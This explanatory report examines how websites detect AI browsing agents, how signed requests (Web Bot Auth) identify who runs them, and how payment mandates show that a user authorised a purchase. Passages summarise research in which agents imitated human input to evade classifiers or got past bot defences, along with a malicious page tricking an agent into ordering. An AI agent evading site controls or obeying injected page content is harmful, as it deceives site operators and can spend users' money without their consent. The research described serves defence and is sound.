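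FP-Agent's classifier had trained on hundreds of visits by each of these agents to the same site, so this result doesn't show that it is seven times as good as Cloudflare's. Cloudflare's free controls are aimed mainly at known crawlers and assistants, and Wang and colleagues didn't test its paid detection. A product that runs on millions of sites also has to keep false positives low among visitors it has never seen.

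Where a test runs from can also affect its result. In the study by Fayolle and colleagues, another free Cloudflare product let even basic scripts through. The researchers suspected that their university's network addresses had too good a reputation to trigger it, and a scraper in a data centre might have done worse.

Finally, a site can recognise an agent and still admit it. Fayolle and colleagues could identify every tool they tested from some part of the technical evidence, yet OpenClaw, and Claude for Chrome with one of its two models, got past every defence, including the combined ones. Turnstile stopped ChatGPT Agent at the verification page but admitted most of the other agents in their ordinary settings. Turnstile did somewhat better here than in the Proof of Human benchmark, where it scored zero, but that benchmark used different agents and counted detections differently.

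### Known visitors and strangers

| Study | Automated visitors | People | Evidence | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 1,000 visits each | 56 students, 546 runs | Browser; behaviour | 0.82; 0.999 |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 1 agent, 1,025 sessions, plus simulated bots | Recordings of CAPTCHA solving | Mainly behaviour | 1.000 for agents |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 12 tools, including 6 agents | The researchers, on two computers | Address; TLS; browser; all three | 0.54; 0.42; 0.93; 0.99 |
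| Jarad and Bıçakcı | Bots in a public database | Benign records, not observed people | TLS | 0.973 |

Perfect scores are less impressive when the test includes the same visitors as the training data. Wang and colleagues trained on 80 percent of their runs and tested on the rest, and they don't say whether they kept each student's runs together. If they divided the runs at random, almost every student in the test had also appeared in training. The classifier could have learned how these 56 students type and scroll, but a shop needs to recognise new customers. Testing on students left out of the training data would show how much this matters.

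The number of human runs also limits what the study can show about false positives. Even if the classifier got a fifth of the 546 human runs (about 109) all right, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 2.7 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. At the invented checkout where agents make 1 percent of visits, that rate would block nearly three customers for each agent caught. The real uncertainty is greater, because several runs by one student are not independent. The students were also all undergraduates, and Wang and colleagues accept that they don't represent the full range of human behaviour.

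Unfamiliar agents are also a problem. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the language model behind an agent from its actions on a page. They reached F1 scores of up to 96 percent across 14 models. But when they changed the harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes, a classifier trained on the old one fell to near chance. They also left one model at a time out of the training data to test whether the classifier would flag it as unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most models scored somewhat above 0.6. A site might still detect an agent it cannot name, because detecting software is easier than identifying the model behind it. However, a new agent can differ from known ones in ways not covered by a classifier's training data.

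Wang and colleagues conclude that current agents don't actively evade detection in their ordinary settings, so the high scores in these studies mostly measure differences that nobody had tried to remove. According to Jarad and Bıçakcı, no published study has tested detection by pointer or keystrokes on real-world bot traffic. Companies that sell such detection have real traffic, but they often don't know for certain which visits were automated.

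### Detection invites imitation

A feature is useful only while people and agents differ on it. Many of the differences are by-products of how developers wrote the agents' software, and developers can change them once sites start blocking their agents. If a classifier still relies on a feature after enough agents match people on it, it may do harm, because it treats a successful imitation as evidence of a person.

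*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that when agents imitated human input, the released FP-Agent classifier classified all 30 sessions as human. Choudhary and colleagues tested several degrees of imitation over 1,274 sessions, and their detector caught every one. The two detectors used different evidence and were tested against different imitations, so both results can be correct, and a high score against one imitation doesn't predict the score against another.

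Defenders can respond by collecting examples of the new behaviour and retraining their classifiers. In one round of this, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that altering the agents' behaviour substantially weakened their classifier, and that retraining it on the altered behaviour largely restored its performance. Retraining takes seconds, but getting correctly labelled examples takes effort. This is easy on a test site, where the researchers send all the agents themselves. It is harder for a live shop, which has to work out which of its recent visitors were agents when the detector it would use for that has just stopped working.

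Each round can also make detectors more likely to mistake people for agents. If agents come to resemble typical customers, a detector has to narrow what it accepts as human to keep catching them, so it will flag more people too. The operator can accept those false positives, let more agents through, or find new evidence, which usually means watching visitors more closely.

Features used for detection can become less useful even when nobody is trying to hide. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during a four-month study, and an ordinary update may be enough to alter a fingerprint. Lee and Elmore of Cloudflare write in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that bots adapt within hours or even minutes. The company therefore plans a detector that updates itself continuously. It also plans to let sites vary how they respond to suspected bots, since a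 bot's developer can learn from a refusal that is always the same. One option would be to show unwanted bots false prices or stock levels. If a site mistook a customer's agent for an unwanted bot, the agent might bring back a wrong price, and neither the agent nor the customer would know.

### Watching the whole visit

Cloudflare began rolling out Precursor, a detector that monitors a visitor's entire session (one continuous visit to a site), on 13 July 2026 (*Precursor introduces session-based bot detection*, 2026). Its script runs on every page and records pointer movement, typing rhythm, which part of the page is active and whether the page is visible. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* also lists scrolling and clipboard use. Cloudflare's servers check whether these signals are consistent with each other and update the visitor's score as the session continues.

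A CAPTCHA checks a visitor once. In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters argue that modern bots can look legitimate for a short time but struggle to reproduce "consistent human behavior over time". This is plausible, because a longer record gives an imitator more chances to make a mistake, and it fits FP-Agent's finding that behavioural evidence improves as a visit goes on. But a longer record doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar people and agents, and neither Elmore and Wolters nor Lee and Elmore give a detection rate or a false positive rate.

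Cloudflare's *Precursor* describes two modes that site owners can choose between. The default works in the background and cannot guarantee that it has verified every session. The stricter mode shows a short challenge to visitors who don't yet have a verified session. In either mode, a visitor who has passed a challenge may face another if their later behaviour looks automated.

In one 24-hour period that August, according to Lee and Elmore, Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones, Cloudflare's term for the domains it manages. Suspicious behaviour often began in the middle of a session. Some sessions also passed from a person to an agent and back. For example, a customer might choose shoes herself and then ask an agent to pay. The four studies gave each visit a single label, which doesn't fit these mixed sessions. A detector that notices the change at the checkout could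 also mistake it for a hijacked account.

### The cost to people's privacy

Precursor has to monitor every visitor to find the agents. Elmore and Wolters write that it records the timing of keystrokes but not which keys are pressed, and that Cloudflare doesn't link the results to accounts or lasting profiles. CyberInsider points out that the system nonetheless extends monitoring from sign-in and checkout pages to routine browsing. Visitors may not know about it unless the site mentions it in its privacy notice, because Cloudflare adds the script as the page passes through its network.

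How people browse can also reveal who they are. Kang and colleagues summarise Crichton and colleagues' study of 150,000 users over two years, which found that users lost 78 to 85 percent of their anonymity within the first minute of a new session. That figure may not apply to Precursor, which the study didn't test and whose records cover a single session on a single site. Still, the study suggests that leaving out names and keystrokes isn't enough to make behavioural data anonymous. Visitors also depend on Cloudflare's decision not to use the data to identify them, and another company could decide otherwise.

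People who use agents also face a security risk, because a malicious site that can tell which language model an agent uses can choose an attack known to work on that model. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected the evidence for identifying the model with only a script on the page, similar to the scripts that sites use to detect bots.

### People who use assistive technology

Elmore and Wolters describe human pointer movement as a wrist moving in an arc, a hand trembling slightly, and a delay between seeing a box and clicking it. This describes someone who can see the page and holds a mouse. A blind customer with a screen reader may never use a pointer. Other people control a computer by voice, with their eyes or with a single switch, and software produces the clicks and text for them. To a detector, this input may look more like automation than like the input of the undergraduates in FP-Agent.

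Some agents read pages the way a screen reader does. Kang and colleagues explain that these agents use the accessibility tree, a structured list of a page's buttons, links and fields. Browsers create this list so that assistive software can present the page to its user. A person or an agent relying on it may move directly from one control to the next, without the scrolling and pointer movement that a detector expects.

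None of the four studies in the table reports a false positive rate for people who use assistive technology. An overall rate could easily hide a serious problem for them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 percent of a shop's customers use such technology, and that the detector wrongly flags 30 percent of them but only 0.7 percent of everyone else. The overall false positive rate would be about 1 percent, the same as in the first example. A flagged customer may then face a CAPTCHA.

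A shop can't readily find these errors in its own records, because browsers don't report whether a visitor is using a screen reader. This protects disabled people's privacy, but to find the errors, the shop or its supplier would have to recruit people who use assistive technology and test the detector with them.

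## Signed requests that say who runs an agent

Even a perfect detector could show the shoe shop only that software was operating the page, and the shop would still have to decide whether to sell the shoes. Slides presented at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describe AI agents as "guilty by association" because sites associate automation with abuse, though Cloudflare points out that sites want some bots and don't want some human visitors.

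A site can instead ask visitors to prove who operates them. If the shop knew that a request came from Meta's Muse, it could set a rule for Muse, and it would know which company to contact about a bad order. An agent that wants to be recognized has no reason to imitate a person, but the site still has to try to tell bots from people among visitors that offer no proof.

### Why names and addresses aren't proof

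Anyone can copy a user-agent string, and millions of requests have falsely used ChatGPT-User's name. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that even an honest agent driving Chromium may need to name Chromium so that pages display properly, although its operator also wants sites to tell it apart from an ordinary browser. The agent can add its own name after the browser's, but an impostor can add the same name.

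A network address is harder to fake, because the server sends its reply there. Many agent providers therefore publish lists of their addresses. But providers often rent their machines from a cloud company, which owns the addresses, and there is little to link an address to the business renting it. Several services, or even several companies, may share an address. Addresses also change hands, so a site's list soon goes out of date. A provider could buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation because of its previous owner.

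A provider could also agree on a password with each site. This works for a few partners, but Muse may visit any shop in the world, and Meta can't arrange passwords with all of them beforehand.

### How Web Bot Auth works

In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, a set of rules for using HTTP Message Signatures. The IETF had published this general method of signing web requests in February 2024 as RFC 9421. The method uses a private key and a public key, two long numbers that a program generates together. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key, but can't use that key to make new signatures.

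For a signed request from Muse, the steps would be:

1. Meta generates a key pair. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a key directory, a small file at a reserved location on a domain it controls.
2. When Muse requests a page, Meta's software signs chosen parts of the request with the private key. It adds the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the directory's address.
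3. The shop's server fetches the directory and finds the key. It keeps a copy, so it doesn't have to fetch the file again for every request.
4. The server checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired.
5. The shop applies its own rule, which may be to admit Muse, limit its requests or block it.

A small shop would probably leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare, whose network already handles its traffic.

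Meunier and Major give a sample request in their draft of the standard. Simplified, and adapted to the shoe shop with invented names and values, it looks like this:

```
GET /running-shoes
Host: shoe-shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="agent-provider.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1792000000; expires=1792010800;
    keyid="k7Qx2m"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=r4Tz9w
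```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Host | The site that the agent is visiting |
| Signature-Agent | Where to find the public keys (the real line has a full secure web address) |
| "@authority", "signature-agent" | What the signature covers: the name of the site, and the location of the keys |
| created, expires | Start and end times, in seconds since the beginning of 1970 |
| keyid | A code computed from the public key, used to pick the right key from the directory |
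| tag | A label for signatures made under Web Bot Auth |
| Signature | The signature itself, shortened to a placeholder |

This signature lasts three hours (10,800 seconds). It covers the name of the site but not the page, so anyone who copied it could use it to request a different page on the same site until it expired. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but not from every system that handles it.

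An agent can reduce this risk by also signing the page's path and the type of request. It can protect the contents of a form by sending and signing a digest, a short code computed from them. Meunier and Major leave all of this optional, and they don't require a digest because most automated traffic only fetches pages. An optional digest suits a crawler better than it suits Muse, which submits card details. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has already been used.

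The server must also record which directory each key came from. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key, which the server stores, and then signs a request with it but names Meta's directory as the source. A server that looked up keys by their codes alone would find the fraudster's key, confirm the signature and attribute the visit to Meta. Meta couldn't detect or stop this, because the server would never have fetched Meta's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key by both its code and its directory's address.

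A server sometimes can't complete the check, for example because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major recommend recording such a request as "unverified", separately from requests with bad signatures. They also recommend judging it by the site's usual methods. Otherwise a fault on one of Meta's servers could make every shop treat Muse as an impostor.

### What a valid signature proves

As Meunier and Major define it, a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. To conclude that Meta runs the agent, the shop also has to know that Meta controls the address. This is easy when the address is on a company's well-known domain. If the domain is unfamiliar, the shop gets little more than a name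 it can recognise next time.

A signature from Muse wouldn't show that the customer had asked for the shoes. If a thief took over her Meta account and used it to order them, the request would carry the same valid signature. Meta's software would also sign the request if a malicious page had tricked Muse into placing the order.

A signature also doesn't show that an agent will behave well. At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025, according to the IETF's minutes (2025), Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity or only use it as a proxy for behaviour, and called it a poor proxy. Reyzelman (2026) likewise argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing an agent's identity isn't enough to decide whether to let it in.

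Knowing who runs an agent helps a site mainly over many visits. The protocol is partly meant to let a site recognise a party it has dealt with before. If hundreds of Muse orders have gone through without trouble, the shop has some reason to accept the next one, and it can stop accepting them if they start to go wrong. But the record is about Muse's users in general, and a change to the model behind Muse could suddenly make it a poor guide. The record is also of little use against an operator who doesn't mind losing it, since anyone can abandon a bad reputation and publish new keys at a new address. Meunier and Major say they designed the protocol for honest clients.

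A site can learn even less from a missing signature. The customer's own browser doesn't sign its requests, and neither do most bots, so the site can't infer from an unsigned request whether the visitor is a person or a program, or whether they have something to hide. The shop would still need a detector for unsigned requests.

Some agents involve more than one company. Meunier and Major describe a user whose agent fetches a page through a remote browser run by someone else. The agent and the browser can each sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. The site then has evidence that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent gave the browser permission to act for it. Their draft leaves such permissions to other standards.

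### A draft already in use

The original request for a working group, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, left out most uses by agents as "more uncertain and complex". The charter that the IETF approved on 23 October 2025, which is on the group's page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers both crawlers and AI agents that visit sites for users. It excludes authenticating the user, rating bots' reputations, defining terms for bots' intent, and detecting bots that don't take part.

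The Montréal meeting came less than two weeks later and went badly for the proposal. Several participants asked what problem the group was trying to solve, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss that question. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. Brian Campbell suggested mTLS, a method that uses fewer resources, in which the visitor presents a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. Cloudflare had proposed a version of this alongside signatures in May 2025, but favoured signatures as easier to adopt because they don't require changes to encryption software.

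The charter called for finished technical specifications by April 2026 and operational guidance by August, but the group didn't adopt its first draft until 1 September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, and the text may still change a good deal. The agenda for the group's July meeting (IETF, 2026) set aside 40 minutes for signatures and another 40 for a proposal to authenticate bots anonymously, so the group hadn't settled on identification as the only approach by then.

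Cloudflare began accepting message signatures in its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025, before the working group for the standard existed.

### Who signs and who checks

| Company | What it signs | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Operator, and later ChatGPT agent | All of Operator's requests, as of May 2025 |
| Amazon | Browsers on Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents | One key for the whole service, with separate keys for customers planned |
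| Google | Google-Agent, the name its agents use on the web | Some requests; experimental as of May 2026 |
| Meta | Muse, and the crawler Meta-WebIndexer | A small number of requests, since about 12 October 2026 |

Rijo also lists Vercel, Shopify and Stytch as companies that have added support, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same signatures.

Meta started signing requests without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed the signatures in traffic and described them on 30 October. Segura inferred that Meta was running a test, but he didn't say how many requests were signed. A day later, Meta's public documentation for its crawlers still described only verification by network address, so a shop relying on that documentation wouldn't have known to look for signatures.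 DataDome now checks Meta's signatures for its customers, but Segura says it still needs fingerprinting to find the rest of Meta's traffic.

Google also advises sites to treat its signatures as additional evidence and to keep checking IP addresses and the names registered for them. A site that admitted only signed requests from Google-Agent would turn away many genuine ones.

The security company HUMAN has built tools to check the signatures from ChatGPT agent. Cloudflare's programme has the most detailed public rules. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a category called signed agents, which Lee's *The age of agents* distinguishes from the company's older category of verified bots. Signed agents generally work for an end user, while verified bots, such as OpenAI's training crawler GPTBot, work for the company that runs them. The platform that runs a signed agent must sign the agent's requests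 and follow Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

Cloudflare requires signed agents to sign their requests but accepts other methods for verified bots, so a crawler can be verified without signing anything. Crawlers also need signatures less, because a search company that has run the same crawler for years can publish an up-to-date list of its IP addresses. A remote browser may serve thousands of unrelated customers from rented machines, so an IP address doesn't identify any of them. Schinazi said in Montréal that most of the group's cases were crawlers, but the signers in the table are mostly agents or platforms that run agents.

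A signature identifies who runs an agent but doesn't make the agent look human. Cloudflare's own remote browser signs its requests, and Cloudflare always gives it a bot score of 1, which means the traffic is certainly automated. A site owner can then admit or block the browser by name. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls for managing personal agents' access.

### Who decides which agents count

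Daniel Gillmor objected in Montréal that sites and bots would keep trying to outwit each other whatever the group did, so the main effect of Web Bot Auth might be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Agent Community applies this objection to Cloudflare's list. To join, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. If an agent's traffic dies away, Cloudflare removes the agent until the traffic resumes. Agent Community considers this both useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping. An agent that someone wrote for herself to buy shoes twice a year would have little chance of being listed.

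The protocol itself needs no gatekeeper, since anyone with a domain can publish a key and start signing. Meunier and Major required that it work without a prior relationship between the agent and the site. The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* warned against creating new "choke points", and the approved version calls for the working group to avoid bottlenecks and address effects on the openness of the web.

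In October 2025 Cloudflare published a format for registries, which are lists of key directories that a site can consult to find agents. Anyone can compile a registry, so there could be many lists instead of one. For example, a consumer group could publish a registry of small agents it had examined, and a shop could choose to trust that registry. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an individual proposal that the working group hasn't adopted, adds a card on which an operator states its agent's purpose, expected request rate and keys.

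This answers the objection to the protocol but not the objection to how sites will use it. Most shops won't compare registries, and will probably keep whatever their security company selects by default. Because so many sites use Cloudflare, a place on its list is worth far more than a place on a little-used one. Browserbase, which is on Cloudflare's list, compares its signature to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. Cloudflare employs one of the draft's two authors, and Google employs the other. Cloudflare also sells bot controls to sites. None of this makes the design wrong, but the companies with the most influence over it are well placed to gain from it.

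Mark Nottingham, whose case for the work had led to the group's formation, agreed in Montréal that reputation could lead to centralisation, because it builds up over time and so favours bots that are already known. John Levine compared the problem to email, where systems for rating senders are still imperfect after three decades of development. Much like a new mail server, a new agent with a valid signature can prove that its messages are its own, but recipients have no reason yet to accept them.

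### Agents on the user's own computer

Meta can keep Muse's private key on its own servers, but Perplexity's Comet runs on the customer's laptop, where anyone who took the program apart could find a key that came with it. A fraudster could copy that key once and sign requests as Comet from then on.

Perplexity could avoid this by signing each request on its own servers, but the laptop would then have to report each requested page to Perplexity. It could instead give each copy of Comet its own key, but a site could use that key to recognise the customer on every visit. Open-source agents have the same problem more obviously, because everyone can read their code. Block's Goose, for example, is designed to run locally. When it uses a remote browser, the company hosting the browser can hold the key, but when it operates the user's own browser, there is no equally safe place to keep a shared key.

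Many local agents will therefore probably go unsigned. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that some agents will arrive through signed channels while others use the customer's ordinary browser. The first check in his diagram is "No signature, no entry." That rule can work at an entrance reserved for agents, but on a shop's ordinary pages it would block every human customer. For agents that carry no evidence, Loosemore recommends controls on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the purchase. The shoe shop could apply these without deciding whether the visitor was Comet or a person.

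### Stolen keys

Someone who steals Meta's private key can sign as Meta anywhere. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a key immediately. Meta would remove the key from its directory, but each site would keep accepting it until the site's stored copy of the directory expired. Copies of the draft's sample directory last 24 hours, so a site that fetched one just before the key was removed could accept the thief's requests for almost another day.

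Shorter storage times would reduce the danger, but would require more frequent fetching and cause more trouble when a directory goes offline. Using a separate key for each agent also limits the damage, since a key stolen from Meta's crawler then wouldn't work for Muse. Even with these risks, signatures are much better than user-agent strings, because an impostor has to steal a key to fake one.

### Anonymity and tracking

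Gillmor imagined a bot run by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that checks what prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it better prices. Eric Rescorla argued more broadly that anonymous browsing is good and that the group should protect sites from heavy traffic without identifying particular bots. Meunier and Major reply in part that signing is voluntary and that their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself. They also write that the protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But they leave that decision to the sites, and a site that readily admits signed agents may become stricter with all other automated visitors. Rescorla and Barnes have since drafted an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), that would let a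 site limit traffic without tying requests to a particular sender.

The risk to users depends on how many of them share a key. Millions of people can use Muse under one identity, so the signature alone doesn't help a shop follow any one of them. Someone who runs her own agent on her own domain signs with a key that only she uses, and every site she visits could recognise it. Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a company, a role or a program and never an individual, but that is hard to follow when only one person uses the key.

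A shared identity causes the opposite problem for the shop. If one Muse user keeps placing fraudulent orders, the shop can't use the signature to block that user without blocking every other Muse user too. Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that sites should be able to recognise users and hold them accountable even when an agent comes between them. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's customers can now block one account behind a shared agent and keep serving the others. They do this with a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for a single account. If every site received the same code for an account, two shops could compare their records and discover that they had the same customer. A different code for each site would prevent that and still let the shoe shop block its fraudster.

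## Proof that a person authorised the agent

A signature can show the shoe shop which company runs an agent, but not whether the customer asked for these shoes at this price. That depends on delegation, which means a user authorising an agent to do certain things for her. An agent can be authorised without having a verified identity. For example, a customer who writes her own shopping script has authorised it, even if no site recognises it.

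### The parts of a grant

Someone who sends a friend to buy running shoes can leave much unsaid, but a shop's software can check the permission given to an agent only if each part is in a form that the software can compare with the order.

| Part | In the shoe order | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The customer | Anyone who can reach her agent could place an order |
| To which agent | Muse | Another program could use a copied grant |
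| For what | One pair of a named model, in her size | Muse could buy anything within the price limit |
| Up to what limit | $130, including delivery | Extra charges could push up the total |
| Until when | Friday evening | Muse could order after she had bought shoes elsewhere |
| How she withdraws it | She cancels it, and the shop can find out that she has | She would have to wait until Friday |

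In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues proposed a framework for showing that a person has authorised an agent. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". OAuth lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect lets a service confirm who has signed in. The framework uses three digital tokens: a user token identifies the person, an agent token identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. A site that checks all three can trace a request to a person responsible for it.

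People usually give instructions in sentences, so the framework also turns them into structured permissions that someone can inspect. This works well for a limit such as "no more than $130", but "not too expensive" has no correct figure. If the agent picks one, the customer has to notice when it picks badly.

Companies have since built many of these pieces, but in separate schemes. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts a working group on purchases by agents, writes that no single protocol covers a full purchase across the web.

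### Buying the shoes with a single-use card

Suppose Muse finds the shoes for $112 plus $8 delivery at a shop that has only an ordinary checkout form. The customer is in the United States and has connected Muse to Link, a Stripe service that stores people's cards. More than a million businesses accept Link directly, but this shop doesn't.

Muse shows her the total of $120 in the chat, and she approves it. Link then issues a single-use virtual card number, which Stripe describes as "scoped to the approved purchase". Muse types this number into the shop's form and never receives her real card details. The shop sends the number for authorisation, as it would for any order, and ships the shoes if the payment goes through.

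So if a malicious page tricked Muse into revealing the card number, that number would soon stop working. Stripe's announcement doesn't explain how Stripe ties the card to the purchase. Card payments normally include the seller and the total but not the items bought, so the card could probably block a $240 charge but not a $120 charge for the wrong shoes.

The arrangement helps the shop less, because nothing in the payment form connects the card number to the approval in the chat. The shop still has no evidence that the customer wanted the order.

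### Approvals a shop can check

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to provide evidence that a person authorised an agent's purchase. It uses signed digital records called mandates, which AAIF divides into open and closed. An open mandate records the user's limits before the agent has found anything to buy. A closed mandate ties the user's approval to a final checkout and payment.

In the shoe order, the open mandates would cover the model, the size, the $130 limit and the Friday deadline. Once Muse had filled the basket, the closed mandates would fix the seller, the shoes and the $120 total. The shop could compare the closed mandates with the order it received. Mastercard and Google have written a companion specification, Verifiable Intent, which defines a record of the approval that the shop and the card's issuer can check independently.

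An agent with an open mandate can buy something while its user is asleep, for example if the price drops below $100. Stripe's arrangement for Muse requires the user to approve every total. This gives the user a chance to catch a mistake, but they have to be available, and someone who approves twenty small purchases a day may stop reading the requests.

A mandate has a similar limit to a signed web request. It shows that someone used the right key to approve certain terms, but not that the customer read them or was the one holding her phone. Companies can also implement the checks badly. AAIF reports that researchers found 33 protocol vulnerabilities across three shopping platforms for agents in July 2026. The attacks exploited weak verification in the payment process and worked whichever language model ran the agent.

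The card networks approach authorisation through the payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the signing method in Web Bot Auth and adds a statement of whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. Akamai, a network company that sells bot management, says the protocol can also pass the user's identity and payment information to the shop. Visa wants to confirm that the card belongs to the person who delegated the purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a limited credential instead of the real card number. Visa, Stripe and American Express have their own versions of this credential, but AAIF notes that nobody has published an open standard that works across networks.

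Much of the early evidence for these payment schemes comes from pilots. According to the research firm Forrester, Visa had completed "hundreds" of transactions by December 2025. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander made what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent, in a controlled setting.

### Ordering without the web page

A shop can also let agents order through an API, an interface that programs use to exchange structured data. Muse would check whether the shoes were in stock, receive a price and submit an order without opening the page made for people, so the shop wouldn't need to analyse pointer movements.

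The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) defines such an interface. Shopify's *AI commerce at scale* (2026) announced it on 11 January as a joint project with Google. In slides from September, Handa (2026), who leads engineering for Google's commerce products, shows that the business and the agent each have a profile listing what they support. They then agree on functions and payment methods that both support. Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* page lists discounts, loyalty programmes, subscriptions and delivery options among the features a shop can offer through UCP.

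An API also makes an approval easier to check. On a web page, an agent has to work out which number is the final price and whether a checkbox adds insurance. A structured order has a separate field for each item and charge, so software can compare the order with a mandate. UCP can use AP2 for this.

OpenAI and Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in 2025 for Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Stripe supplies a Shared Payment Token that hides the customer's payment details. Forrester found that few US consumers used Instant Checkout. OpenAI announced the feature's closure in March 2026, then narrowed its use of ACP to helping people find products. Walmart said that products sold inside the chatbot had a third of the conversion rate of those that shoppers had to click through to its site to buy. The two selections of products may have differed, so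 the checkout might not account for the whole gap.

Forrester reports that Alipay's AI payment service reached 120 million transactions by February 2026, mainly for food and drinks that people ordered through chat in Alibaba's Qwen app. Alibaba owns the app and the shopping service behind it, so it didn't have to persuade thousands of independent shops to adopt a new interface.

| Scheme | What the user approves | What the agent carries | What the shop can check | If there is a dispute |
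|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Instructions that Visa records as a mandate | A signed request, with user and payment information | Which agent it is, whether it is paying, and for whom | Visa can consult the recorded mandate |
| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | Terms, if used with Verifiable Intent | A limited card credential | The payment, and the approval under Verifiable Intent | Shop and issuer can consult the approval |
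| AP2 (Google) | Limits in advance, or a final order | Signed mandates; the means of payment comes from elsewhere | Whether the order matches the approval | The mandates are evidence |
| ACP (OpenAI and Stripe) | An order in the chat | A Shared Payment Token | The order and payment | The shop is the seller |
| UCP (Google and Shopify) | Depends on the payment method | A profile, an order and an agreed means of payment | The order, and mandates if both sides use AP2 | The shop is the seller |

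### Who pays for a mistake

ACP and UCP both leave the shop as the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale. The customer therefore asks the shop for a refund, and the shop deals with the bank if she disputes the payment. But that doesn't settle who should ultimately pay for an agent's mistake.

If a thief used her account to order the shoes, the US Truth in Lending Act limits her liability for the unauthorised use of her credit card to $50. Under card network rules, the shop often has to bear the rest of the loss for online orders, so it has good reason to want proof that she authorised the order.

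If Muse buys the wrong shoes, the customer may be in a weaker position. The rules under that Act define unauthorised use as use by a person who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority, and that brings the cardholder no benefit. She authorised Muse to buy shoes and approved the total, so her bank could argue that the payment was authorised and that her complaint is about Muse. The definition was written with people who borrow or steal cards in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to software that misunderstood an instruction. She might have to rely on the shop's returns policy or ask Meta to compensate her.

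A signed approval would at least help establish what happened. In Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, Jalpesh Chitalia of Visa describes keeping a record of what the user explicitly approved so that the parties can use it to resolve a dispute. The record would support her if she approved size 39 and Muse ordered size 42, but it would support the shop if Muse wrote 42 in the approval and she tapped "yes" without noticing. In either case, someone still has to apply a rule about who pays, and Chitalia expects the network's rules to become "very important" for holding parties accountable.

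### The Personal Agent Protocol

Payment schemes don't help much with a customer's other dealings with a company, such as checking a booking or returning a jacket. On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced an open standard for such dealings. Sierra's page *Bret Taylor* lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as partners. Sierra published a draft three days later and version 1.0 on 13 November.

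At present, a company either blocks an agent or lets it sign in as the user and do everything she can. The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", is meant to replace this "all or nothing" choice. Under Poppy, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and require her approval for a booking.

A company first publishes a file at a fixed address on its site, listing how agents can connect and sign in. If a task needs the customer's account, she signs in on the company's page through OAuth and chooses what access to give. The company can also allow the agent to sign in with her password. One session then covers the company's APIs, customer-service agent and web pages. When the agent opens a page, its browser sends proof of which session it is using, and the company applies the customer's permissions there too. Either the customer or the company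 can revoke access.

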